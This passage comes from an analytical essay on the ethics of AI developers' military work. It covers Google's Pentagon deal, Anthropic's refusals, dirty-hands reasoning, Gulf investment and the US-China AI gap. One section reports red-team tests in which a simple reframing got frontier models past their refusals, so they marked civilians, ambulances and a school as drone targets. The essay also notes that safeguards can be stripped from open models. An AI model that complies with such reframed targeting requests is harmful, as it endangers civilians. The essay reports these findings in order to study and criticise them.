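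Developers who supply a general model for any lawful use normally cooperate at most materially in any war crimes committed with it, since they don't want anyone to commit them. But some contribute quite directly. According to press reports that Turner quotes, Google's 2026 agreement requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. A company that loosens a safeguard at a customer's request contributes much more directly to what the customer then does than one that sells the same software to everybody.

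The same reports quote a clause under which Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but add that Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Turner concludes that the clause binds nobody. He rejects the defence that Google merely failed to forbid something, writing that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". This seems right, because ignorance excuses people who could not have found out, whereas Google agreed to terms under which it would probably not find out, with a customer that had openly demanded freedom from limits.

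Schwarz is more concerned with the individual employee. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, she thinks employees who disapprove of what their company does cannot justify staying just because it also does good things. They have to ask whether they can reconcile their job with the values they hold outside it. She also draws on Günther Anders, a philosopher of technology who in 1964 wrote a public letter to the son of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. Anders thought people who become parts of a technical system lose the ability to feel responsible for what it does. The comparison is extreme, but an engineer who improves a general-purpose model and never sees a target list could lose that ability too. Schwarz acknowledges that leaving is hard for someone with a good salary and a family.

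Schwarz and Neil Renic, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, discussed the Anthropic dispute in *When AI meets the military*. In an earlier article, as Schwarz's interviewer summarised it, they argued that the laws of war become hollow when societies stop caring about the values behind them. If so, a supplier cannot leave ethics to the law, because the law depends on people such as the supplier's staff taking ethics seriously.

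The complicity argument also applies to Anthropic. Truthdig's *Why Anthropic's Anti-War Rhetoric Is a Charade* points out that the company happily served the military before the dispute. Anthropic refused two uses but continued to offer Claude for operational planning, so it shares responsibility for the operations it helps to plan. Its best answer is that most of this work is innocent, but that answer relies on the right of self-defence rather than on clean hands.

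### Turner's campaign at Google

Turner's account of how he argued against the Pentagon deal inside Google is unusually detailed, but it is only his version, and he admits that some of it is guesswork. He began in January 2026 by trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers had killed at least two people. He widened his campaign in late February, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic and he read that Google was close to letting the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose.

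Turner decided that Google could ignore a hundred resignations but not the loss of one irreplaceable person, and he chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, its family of AI models. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as had Demis Hassabis and DeepMind as an organisation. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, then asked him to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Dean signed. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the Google signatures added to the doubts of Pentagon officials, who remembered that the company had dropped a military contract in 2018 and feared it would do so again.

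Turner also used days of leave to write a 25-page alternative to "any lawful use". It would have required human control over each attack and banned the use of AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. It would have allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. A review body of seven senior staff would have advised on contracts, and an annual report to AI employees would have disclosed any time Google's leaders overruled that body. Turner sent the plan to Hassabis on April 1. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner says they never gave him an evaluation. Later that month, Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that Google had signed. He left on June 9.

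Google did not always give way. In February it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Turner welcomes the decision but thinks such a review can do little under a contract that allows any lawful use, because the company does not learn of particular uses in advance.

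Dean left in August to found a start-up, and no public evidence links his departure to the deal. The same week, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) listed delayed models, the loss of researchers and employee protests over the Pentagon deal among the pressures on Google, but did not say that the deal caused the change.

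### Promises made for hard times

Hassabis had already defended Google's 2025 revision in an interview. The interviewer recalled that DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 had come with a ban on military use of its technology, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, so Google had to work with governments. He added, "Nothing's changed about our principles." In his account, the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

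Turner replies that this is not a principle. He thinks a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. The 2018 text supports him on the facts, since the balancing test applied to only one of the four items on Google's list.

A company makes a promise of this kind because its judgment may be under strain later, when competitors are gaining, the government is insisting and a lot of money is at stake. If its leaders may drop the promise whenever they think the benefits outweigh the harms, the promise has no effect, because they would have refused the work anyway when they thought the harms were greater. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, adds that people who break a pledge under pressure teach everyone who deals with them to discount the next one. Pentagon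 officials were wary of Google because it had once listened to its staff and given up a contract, which suggests that the reverse is also true.

A limit can constrain a company for a time even if it later gives way under pressure. According to Turner, Google's 2018 principles led it to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. But nothing made the principles hard to repeal. Turner's proposed review body was meant to change this, since Google could have dissolved it only after giving notice and disclosing any outstanding breaches.

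The best argument against such promises also comes from Hassabis. He told his biographer that it is "not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance" because people will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He prefers to earn trust inside the company and take part in decisions as they come up. He has a point about Google's old ban, which would have covered the partially autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses to defend itself. But a company that has drawn a line badly should redraw it in public and explain why, rather than replace it with a general test. Turner also doubts the value of having a say from inside, because an insider faces the same pressure as any board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. He points out that the contract contains no binding limit. This supports his doubt but doesn't prove it, since he admits that Hassabis may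 have averted something worse.

Another defence of dropping a commitment goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that someone who keeps his promises where nobody else does makes himself "a prey to others". Supporters of the geopolitical case could say the same about keeping a ban on military AI while China ignores it. Coady grants that Hobbes's argument makes more sense for obligations that depend on agreement than for others, so it would apply well to an arms control treaty that the other side was breaking. But Google made its promise in response to its own staff, and never made it depend on Chinese restraint.

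### Clean hands at other people's expense

Critics of refusal say that it keeps the refuser's conscience clean while other people suffer the consequences. Max Weber contrasted the attitude that "the Christian does rightly and leaves the results with the Lord" with a politician's duty to answer for foreseeable results. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) raises the problem for AI, criticising a system in which one founder's conscience can set the rules for military technology and warning that unilateral withdrawal is dangerous when American forces are engaged in their largest operation in a generation.

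Refusers can answer much of this. Their concern need not be for themselves. The Catholic scholars object on behalf of people whom a machine might kill without anyone judging the case, and Amodei on behalf of Americans whose lives the government could reconstruct from purchased data. Refusers have also made sacrifices. Anthropic lost its government business, and Turner was unemployed when he published his essay. These sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they don't help a soldier who has to manage without the software.

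A narrow refusal is easier to defend than a broad one. Amodei offered the Pentagon every use of Claude except two, and a smooth handover if it preferred another supplier. The Pentagon chose to go without Claude altogether, so it bears part of the responsibility for any harm that resulted. Turner similarly argues that a company can accept the whole case about China and still supply only the ethical uses. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would still have supplied its models. People who wanted Google to refuse all classified work cannot make this defense. Turner signed their letter even though he thought it drew the line in the wrong place, because he preferred that line to none.

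Refusing to do something is hard to defend if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. Primoratz asks absolutists to imagine a people that faces extermination and can save itself only by attacking enemy civilians. He doubts that anyone could tell such a people to accept its fate because an exception would weaken the rule. A company is also in a worse position to insist on principle than Levy-Haas, who was risking her own life, because it would mostly be risking other people's lives.

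The Catholic scholars face a version of this problem even without a catastrophe. To show how unreliable today's models are, they mention Waymo, which expects its self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. If a weapon were ten times better than soldiers at sparing bystanders, the scholars would still forbid it, and more bystanders would die. They can reply that a death no person judged necessary is a wrong of its own, but bystanders might reasonably prefer the weapon that is less likely to kill them.

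Turner's view of promises is less severe. He thinks someone who signed the 2018 pledge and now works for a company with a contract like Google's has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, quit, or say plainly that they no longer hold it and why. The third would let a signer who believed in the emergency act on that belief. Hassabis gave the danger as his reason for working with governments, but he also said that nothing had changed.

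## The case for doing the wrong openly and within limits

A developer could also do military work, admit that part of it is wrong, and refuse to cross certain lines. This comes close to Walzer's original idea of dirty hands. Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian writer and former politician, took a similar view of how democracies should fight terrorism, and asked how free societies could "resort to the lesser evil without succumbing to the greater". An article at History News Network traces his view to Walzer and objects to the assumption that a country does wrong when it uses unsavoury methods to defend itself.

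That objection matters here too, because the position makes sense only if the company has a real wrong to admit. Google's broken promise to its staff is a plausible example, as is helping with operations that kill civilians.

### What accepting guilt requires

Walzer separates guilt from sadness by contrasting a politician who orders torture with Augustine's melancholy soldier, who knows that his war is just and that killing is still terrible. The soldier is sad about something he was permitted to do, but Walzer expects the politician to feel guilty. Someone who was "a politician and nothing else" would pretend that his hands were clean.

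Walzer finds answers in Machiavelli, Weber and Camus to what should happen after a leader does wrong for good ends, and these would suit a company to different degrees. If Machiavelli's prince succeeds, people excuse him only in the sense that they decide the results were worth it, or praise him and forget his crimes. A developer whose models helped to win a war could expect the same, and few people would ask what became of its promises. Walzer doesn't think success can absolve anyone. He writes that "history has no powers of absolution", although the victims might absolve a wrongdoer.

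A chief executive who tells the staff how painful a decision was resembles Weber's politician, who decides for himself how much to suffer. Walzer thinks such suffering sometimes needs to be expressed publicly because, like punishment, it confirms that the act was wrong. He also thinks it sometimes needs to be limited, since nobody wants to be ruled by people who believe they have lost their souls.

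On Camus's view, a wrongdoer who has undergone the fitting penalty has hands as clean as human hands can be. In a footnote, Walzer mentions Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop who suggested that soldiers who had killed in war should abstain from communion for three years. Basil was thinking of impurity more than guilt, but his penance deprived soldiers of something they valued, ended after a set time, and was visible enough that other people could tell whether they were observing it.

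A company that followed this model would admit the wrong in public, accept a real penalty for it, make amends to the people it wronged and let an outsider judge whether it had done enough.

Developers have come nowhere near a public admission of guilt. The terms of the 2025 military contracts, which Biddle reported, became public only because The Intercept sued for them. Anthropic disclosed more in the prospectus for its share listing. Overton (2026), writing for the charity Action on Armed Violence in *Anthropic's prospectus*, finds that the document reveals the limits of the company's safeguards and of human oversight. But a prospectus warns investors about risks to their money, whereas an admission of guilt would have to address the people whom a failed safeguard might kill.

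The penalty has to be for the wrong itself. Anthropic lost a great deal in its dispute with the Pentagon, including its contract, as Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounted. According to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, the Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that 90% of its classified AI workload had left the company. A court also ruled for the Pentagon in September, by two votes to one, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Пентагон победил Anthropic в суде из-за ограничений на автономное оружие*. However, Anthropic suffered these losses for refusing two uses of Claude, not for any operation it helped to plan, which is where its moral remainder would lie. A fitting penalty would be to give up the profit from military work that turned out to harm civilians.

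The right amends depend on who was wronged. Google could offer employees who had relied on its 2018 list a say over the next contract, or generous terms if they wanted to leave. Civilians harmed in an operation have a stronger claim, but a supplier to a classified network may never learn who they are. The supplier could still press the military to investigate and pay compensation, and could set aside its own money for compensation.

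Walzer could think of no judge for guilty politicians except the priest in the confessional. Courts and regulators can hold companies to laws and contracts, but usually not to their published principles. In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired US Army officer Scott Rutter proposes a standing independent panel with members from AI companies, the armed forces, intelligence agencies, Congress, the law, civil liberties groups and allied nations. It would set binding standards for human control over lethal force and for domestic surveillance. The same panel could also hear a developer explain why it broke a commitment.

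### The Gulf investment memo

The clearest record of an AI executive admitting a decision's moral drawbacks concerns investment, not military work. In July 2025, Wired obtained a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) noted that Anthropic had turned down Saudi money a year earlier, citing national security. Amodei now estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier of AI without that money.

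According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he acknowledged to his staff that the investment would "enrich dictators", called this a real downside and said he was "not thrilled about it". He described a race to the bottom in which AI companies gained by moving closer to Gulf governments, and wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." He promised that the investments would be narrow and purely financial, so that investors gained no leverage over the company. But Kurko reports that he conceded the prospect of money in later rounds could give them "some soft power".

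Amodei's situation resembles that of Walzer's candidate, who makes a deal with the ward boss although his supporters trust him not to. Neither faced an emergency. Amodei might have argued that democracies needed Anthropic to keep up, but the passages that reached the press are about the company's position relative to its rivals.

The candidate believes he is guilty, however, while Amodei's regret is closer to the sadness of Augustine's soldier. In a message to his staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on, and someone who thinks a rule is unworkable is unlikely to feel guilty for breaking it. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) adds that he dismissed the likely charge of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache". The published passages don't mention a penalty or amends.

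In September 2025 Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the Emirates' national security adviser, took part in a $30 billion round in February 2026 and a $65 billion round in May.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that part-ownership by a government that relies heavily on AI surveillance suggests Anthropic's case against authoritarianism is cynical. That conclusion goes too far, because The Intercept itself thinks MGX's stake is probably small, and people do take money from governments they sincerely oppose. Amodei's complaint about a race to the bottom also has some support, since MGX owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI too, according to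 Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). But the memo illustrates what Walzer distrusted in Weber's politician, since Amodei's regret may have been entirely sincere and yet had no consequences for the company.

### Amodei's rule

Amodei has given more thought to limits than to guilt. In his January 2026 essay, he proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He compared a democracy's AI tools to an immune system, which the body needs to fight disease but can turn against it. On this basis he called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate". He considered fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder cases because both have legitimate uses in defending a democracy.

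The rule has an advantage over most limits on emergency action, which become harder to defend as the danger grows. If the danger is that people will lose the power to remove their rulers, a greater danger is no reason to take that power from them at home. Democracies have suspended liberties in wartime and restored them afterwards, but Amodei worries that AI needs so few people to operate it that a government might never have to restore them.

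It is hard to say what counts as being like an autocracy, since autocracies and democracies both have armies, spies and state secrets. The rule gives clear answers only if being like an autocracy means that a government is free from control by its own people. On that reading, it does not protect foreigners. Britain burned German cities without becoming less democratic, so the rule would not have forbidden the bombing, most of which Walzer thought criminal.

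The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei considers the same tools legitimate when a democracy uses them against autocratic adversaries. The Decoder also doubts that the limit on domestic use will hold. Claude reaches classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants. The Decoder accepts that this does not fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines, but the arrangement shows how one supplier can serve both foreign defence and domestic enforcement.

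Amodei partly answers this by suggesting that some large-scale surveillance, some propaganda and certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity, which would protect people everywhere. But this is a proposal for international norms, and Anthropic's contract went no further than two domestic and technical limits. The rule also differs from dirty hands reasoning because Amodei thinks the uses it permits are legitimate, whereas Walzer would ask whether some of them were wrongs for which someone still had to answer.

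### Why the two limits differ

Anthropic's two refusals look like a pair, but Amodei's reasons for them would lead to different conclusions as AI improves.

The surveillance limit rests on democratic values, and the case for it gets stronger as AI improves. In January, Amodei gave the example of a government recording every public conversation. He thought this would probably be constitutional in the United States, and that AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. The limit protects only Americans, though. Amodei said in his February statement that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

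One reason to limit a ban on mass surveillance to domestic use is that a government can use files on its own citizens to stay in power, which it can't do by watching another country's voters. Yet the Catholic scholars who supported Anthropic in court argued that mass surveillance violates human dignity, and foreigners have as much dignity as Americans. Anyone who accepts their argument should regard sweeping surveillance of foreigners as wrong too. A company that helped with it on grounds of defence would then have a wrong to admit.

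The weapons limit rests mainly on what models cannot yet do. Amodei objected that models were unreliable, that guardrails were missing, and that without oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgment of trained troops. All of this could change, and some of it is changing. Anthropic reported in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) that on some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what only a few highly trained experts could do before. These tasks included finding people from fragments of information and engineering drones to hit a moving target.

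Anthropic also published tests in which the evaluation company Andon Labs gave 15 models five drone-related tasks. By mid-2026 the best scores on four of them had come close to the baseline, while the best score on the fifth, reconstructing a scene, was about 47%. Anthropic warned that pressure to reduce human oversight might intensify.

There are signs of that pressure. Human Rights Watch (2026) observed that the Pentagon's January memorandum on AI apparently removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise human judgment. Amodei wrote in January that fully autonomous weapons were coming but "not here today". Small Wars Journal has since described a test in Ukraine in which drones reportedly had full authority to choose and kill targets. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

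Amodei had a stronger argument available. In January his main fear about autonomous weapons was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so that a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. More reliable weapons would make this worse. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) likewise treats the human in the "kill chain", the series of decisions that leads to a strike, as a protection for democracy. A limit based on this argument would still apply after a model passed a reliability test. Amodei's later acceptance of such weapons against foreign adversaries fits his rule, but it relies on the law to prevent an army of drones from being used at home.

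It is not dishonest to drop a limit once the reason for it is gone. An engineer who won't approve a bridge until it is strengthened breaks no promise when he later approves it. But people who admired Anthropic for refusing to build machines that kill may have mistaken a temporary technical judgment for a permanent moral one. It would help them if the company announced in advance what it would consider reliable enough to lift the limit.

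### Whether the models refuse

Contracts bind only the customers who sign them. Anyone else who wants to use a model in a weapon is restricted only by the developer's general rules, the filters around the model and the model's training to refuse. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published in November, examined how much these safeguards would stop. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

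In the first of three tests, the researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine as a 3D scene, with soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They placed almost 200 camera views in it and asked models to mark targets in images from kamikaze, bomber and observer drones. In the second, a model surveyed a battlefield through a drone's camera and reported whether it could see people. Each time it reported seeing people, a strike followed, and the model then saw an image of the aftermath. In one version, the model also chose where the drone went next. The third test used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where an elementary school stands beside a military complex. An American strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

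The models usually complied. About half identified targets at once, as Terrill (2026) reported in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, and a simple change in how the researchers framed the task got past nearly all the refusals. No filter blocked a request. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated, and many marked the school. Most kept going after seeing casualties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations in one survey and saw an aftermath image after 20 of its reports. According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ моделі можна обманом змусити ідентифікувати цивільних осіб як військові цілі*, none of the models did well, and Anthropic's did worst.

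Vals AI did not measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon, whether they would comply with the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in American military systems. The researchers also did not ask the models to decide on a strike, which models typically refuse to do. Most of the drone images were artificial.

The tests still give some support to Amodei's claim that models should not choose targets alone, since a soldier who marked an ambulance for attack would be unfit for the job. They also show that his limit existed in a contract and hardly at all in the product. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that its own tests showed why its platform needed safeguards, and mentioned a new filter. Two months later, no filter stopped Vals AI's requests. The filter may cover other tasks, such as designing weapons. But a developer that wants credit for a limit should either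 build it into the model or explain that it applies only to customers who have agreed to it.

### Cheap confessions and selective lines

One worry about this approach is that a company could express regret, sign the contract and keep the money. The Gulf memo supports this worry, at least for private regret. Refusal can also be profitable, and The Intercept argues that the quarrel with the Pentagon gave Anthropic a marketing advantage.

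No developer has publicly described loosening its restrictions on military work as a wrong, and some probably would have if doing so carried little risk. An admission would give employees and critics, and possibly lawyers, something to cite the next time the company wanted an exception. Deciding how large the penalty should be is harder. Walzer wants the stakes to be high because leaders override moral rules without being certain that they have found the best way to their ends, and he doesn't want them to do it "too quickly or too often". Companies would treat a small penalty as a routine expense, but would never admit a wrong if the penalty were ruinous. Nobody has worked out what penalty would be enough for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

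Critics also call Anthropic's lines arbitrary. Rutter points out that Claude supported the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which struck more than 1,700 targets in its first 72 hours, while the company objected to two uses it had itself singled out. He calls this "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He also thinks a company that keeps building products it predicts will cause mass unemployment has no moral authority over the military.

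The point about jobs is weak, because a company can be wrong about one thing and right about another, and Rutter himself calls the company's concerns about weapons and surveillance legitimate. He also complains that Amodei seeks private contract terms in place of public rules for military AI. But in January Amodei called for laws against AI surveillance, perhaps a constitutional amendment, and for oversight of powerful AI systems by branches of government other than the executive.

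The point about targeting is stronger. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Dorsey and a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team argue that the companies' red lines set "a remarkably low bar". By focusing on weapons with no human involved, the red lines draw attention away from the tools that developers are helping to build now, which select, rank and check targets for people to approve. Amodei gave this criticism some support when he wrote that, to his knowledge, neither exception had limited the military's use of Claude. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets alone, its mistakes also matter when an officer has little time to check its list.

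Amodei's rule explains fairly well why domestic surveillance is forbidden, but not why help with targeting, which it permits, should be innocent. A company that took the idea of dirty hands seriously would not have to claim that it was. It could refuse the two uses, do the targeting work because it believed a democracy needed it, and then answer for the results by publishing the errors it learned of, paying towards compensation and accepting an outside body's decision on whether to continue.

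## Whether the danger is near and whether dropping a commitment would avert it

Researchers have often measured how close China is to the United States in AI, but hardly anyone has measured whether a company makes people safer by dropping a commitment. A developer that cites an emergency to justify dropping one needs evidence on both points. It must also show that losing to China would be bad enough to justify the decision, and that no milder step would help.

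### How far behind the Chinese models are

The most careful public estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined up to then. CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI found the scores that best fit all the results. On these scores, DeepSeek V4 was about as able as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

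In DeepSeek's own results, its model performed as well as American models that were only two months old. These results differ from CAISI's mainly because the two chose different tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 96%. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. On CAISI's combined scale, if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

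Reports that the gap has vanished tend to rely on percentages. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at about 3% in October. But a few points can correspond to a lag of many months, as DeepSeek's science score shows.

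Other estimates, in months, of the gap between Chinese and American models are fairly consistent. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model from June with American models from the previous December and February. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted figures for cyberattack skills from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (2026). Some of the estimates cover all open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the strongest of these are mostly Chinese.

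| Source | What it compared | Lag behind the best American or closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all skills | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all skills | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | About 4 months |
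| AISI, quoted by Clark | Recent open-weight models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |

The evidence on cyber skills changes quickly. In May, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous ones. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The British and American institutes then tested K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed its cyber skills well below those of the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. When tested on turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained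 the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

In November two committees of the US House of Representatives reached the more alarming conclusion that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. According to their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), an American developer found in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The committees put the lag at five months, so its safety had changed more than its length. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

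Observers disagree about where the gap is heading. A week after the House report, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, predicted a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a better one's outputs. An essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, written from the Chinese side, put the best Chinese models a full generation behind Anthropic's Fable 5 but described them as catching up for now. State of AI, which tracks a forecast that a Chinese model will reach the frontier, noted that several had made the top five on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, but none had taken and held first place.

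The dates Aschenbrenner and Amodei gave for very powerful AI, 2027 or soon after, are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Whether such AI would let one state dominate others is a separate question.

On this evidence, China, an authoritarian state, is close behind the United States but not about to overtake it. If AI research starts to accelerate itself, a six-month lead could be decisive, but the United States would hold it. If it doesn't, China can probably keep catching up, as it has since 2023. The danger is near only if China could erase the lead shortly before the acceleration, through theft, copying or a breakthrough of its own. Nobody can rule this out, since the lag has varied between four and fourteen months, but the danger is much less definite than an army preparing to cross the Channel.

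### What the Chinese military is asking for

For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown's CSET studied more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They found requests for software that helps commanders choose targets, for sensors that can find American ships and submarines, and for ways to counter American satellites. One tender was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers write that the Chinese military hopes AI will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

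Most of the tenders had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers found no major weapons systems among them, but they could see only unclassified documents. Their evidence shows that China is working seriously on military AI, but not how much of it has reached the troops.

Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States even if an American system is better, so the gap between the two countries' systems is the wrong thing to watch. He also says Chinese firms have neither the legal grounds nor the political freedom to refuse a request from the Communist Party, though he acknowledges that practical difficulties slow the Chinese military's use of commercial AI.

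If Remler is right, the danger is nearer than the measurements of the gap suggest. The House committees give an example from South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks this autumn, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But defences are the main response needed to this kind of danger, and the weapons ban in Google's old list never prevented Google from helping with defences.

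### An emergency that lasts for years

Walzer thought Britain's emergency lasted about two years, so an emergency need not be brief. In the same book he described the nuclear standoff between the superpowers as a supreme emergency that had become permanent. A developer could cite that in its favour. However, missiles can arrive within half an hour on any day of a standoff, whereas the danger from AI is predicted to come later.

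In the strongest form of the geopolitical case, a danger is near if the last chance to prevent it will soon pass. That is a reasonable way to think about nearness, but it requires a rough date. If 2027 goes by without runaway progress, someone who relied on Aschenbrenner's date should either withdraw the claim or explain why a new date deserves more trust. Otherwise, they could keep postponing the date indefinitely.

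Necessity also becomes harder to prove as time passes. On the night of a flood, a mayor can take over a hotel to house people without asking anyone. If she still has the hotel three years later, the flood no longer justifies this, because she has had time to build shelters or ask the council for a law. Similarly, a developer that dropped a limit in early 2025 has had almost two years to find another way to reduce the danger, or to ask its staff and the public whether they accept the change.

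Developers could tie an exception to a measurement, though none has done so. A company could promise to restore its old limit if CAISI's estimate of the American lead stayed above a year for two successive tests, or if the United States and China reached a verifiable agreement. The measurement might be wrong, as American estimates of a missile gap were in the late 1950s, but the public could still check whether the company had kept its word.

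### An emergency that developers helped to create

AI companies are building the technology whose power they fear in Chinese hands. Amodei attributed the sudden speed of progress this year mainly to AI helping to build its successors, which the companies chose to do. The House committees found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fake accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. Part of the Chinese progress that worries American developers therefore comes from their own products.

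Someone who causes an emergency can still have a duty to act in it. A man who carelessly starts a fire in a boarding house should break down a locked door to let the lodgers out. But he can't say that circumstances beyond his control forced him to do it, and he owes the landlord for the fire damage as well as the door. In the same way, a developer that helped to create the danger might be right to drop a commitment, but it has a weaker excuse and owes more afterwards.

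The comparison supports the developer even less if dropping the commitment adds to the danger, as breaking the door would if it let in air that spread the fire. Coady requires anyone who pleads necessity to try to change the circumstances that produced it. Anthropic can point to its delay in training its next model and its campaign for limits on chip sales. A company that pleaded the danger from China while building more powerful models as fast as it could, and did nothing to slow the race, would fail this condition.

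A developer might reply that if it had stayed out, someone else would have built the same models. That may be true, but a developer that uses this argument has to accept it for military contracts too.

### Losing lives and losing a way of life

Coady's objection that Walzer confuses the death of a people with the end of its way of life matters more for AI than it did for Britain. Much of what the House committees fear is dependence on Chinese models. They compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to set aside $5 billion to replace. Replacing widely used models would be harder and probably more expensive, but it would not destroy a people or even its institutions.

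Conquest would be far worse, but a people can recover from an occupation unless AI makes it permanent, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear. A change in a people's way of life would then be much closer to communal death, because nobody could undo it. This seems to be the best answer to Coady, though it depends entirely on runaway progress making AI that decisive.

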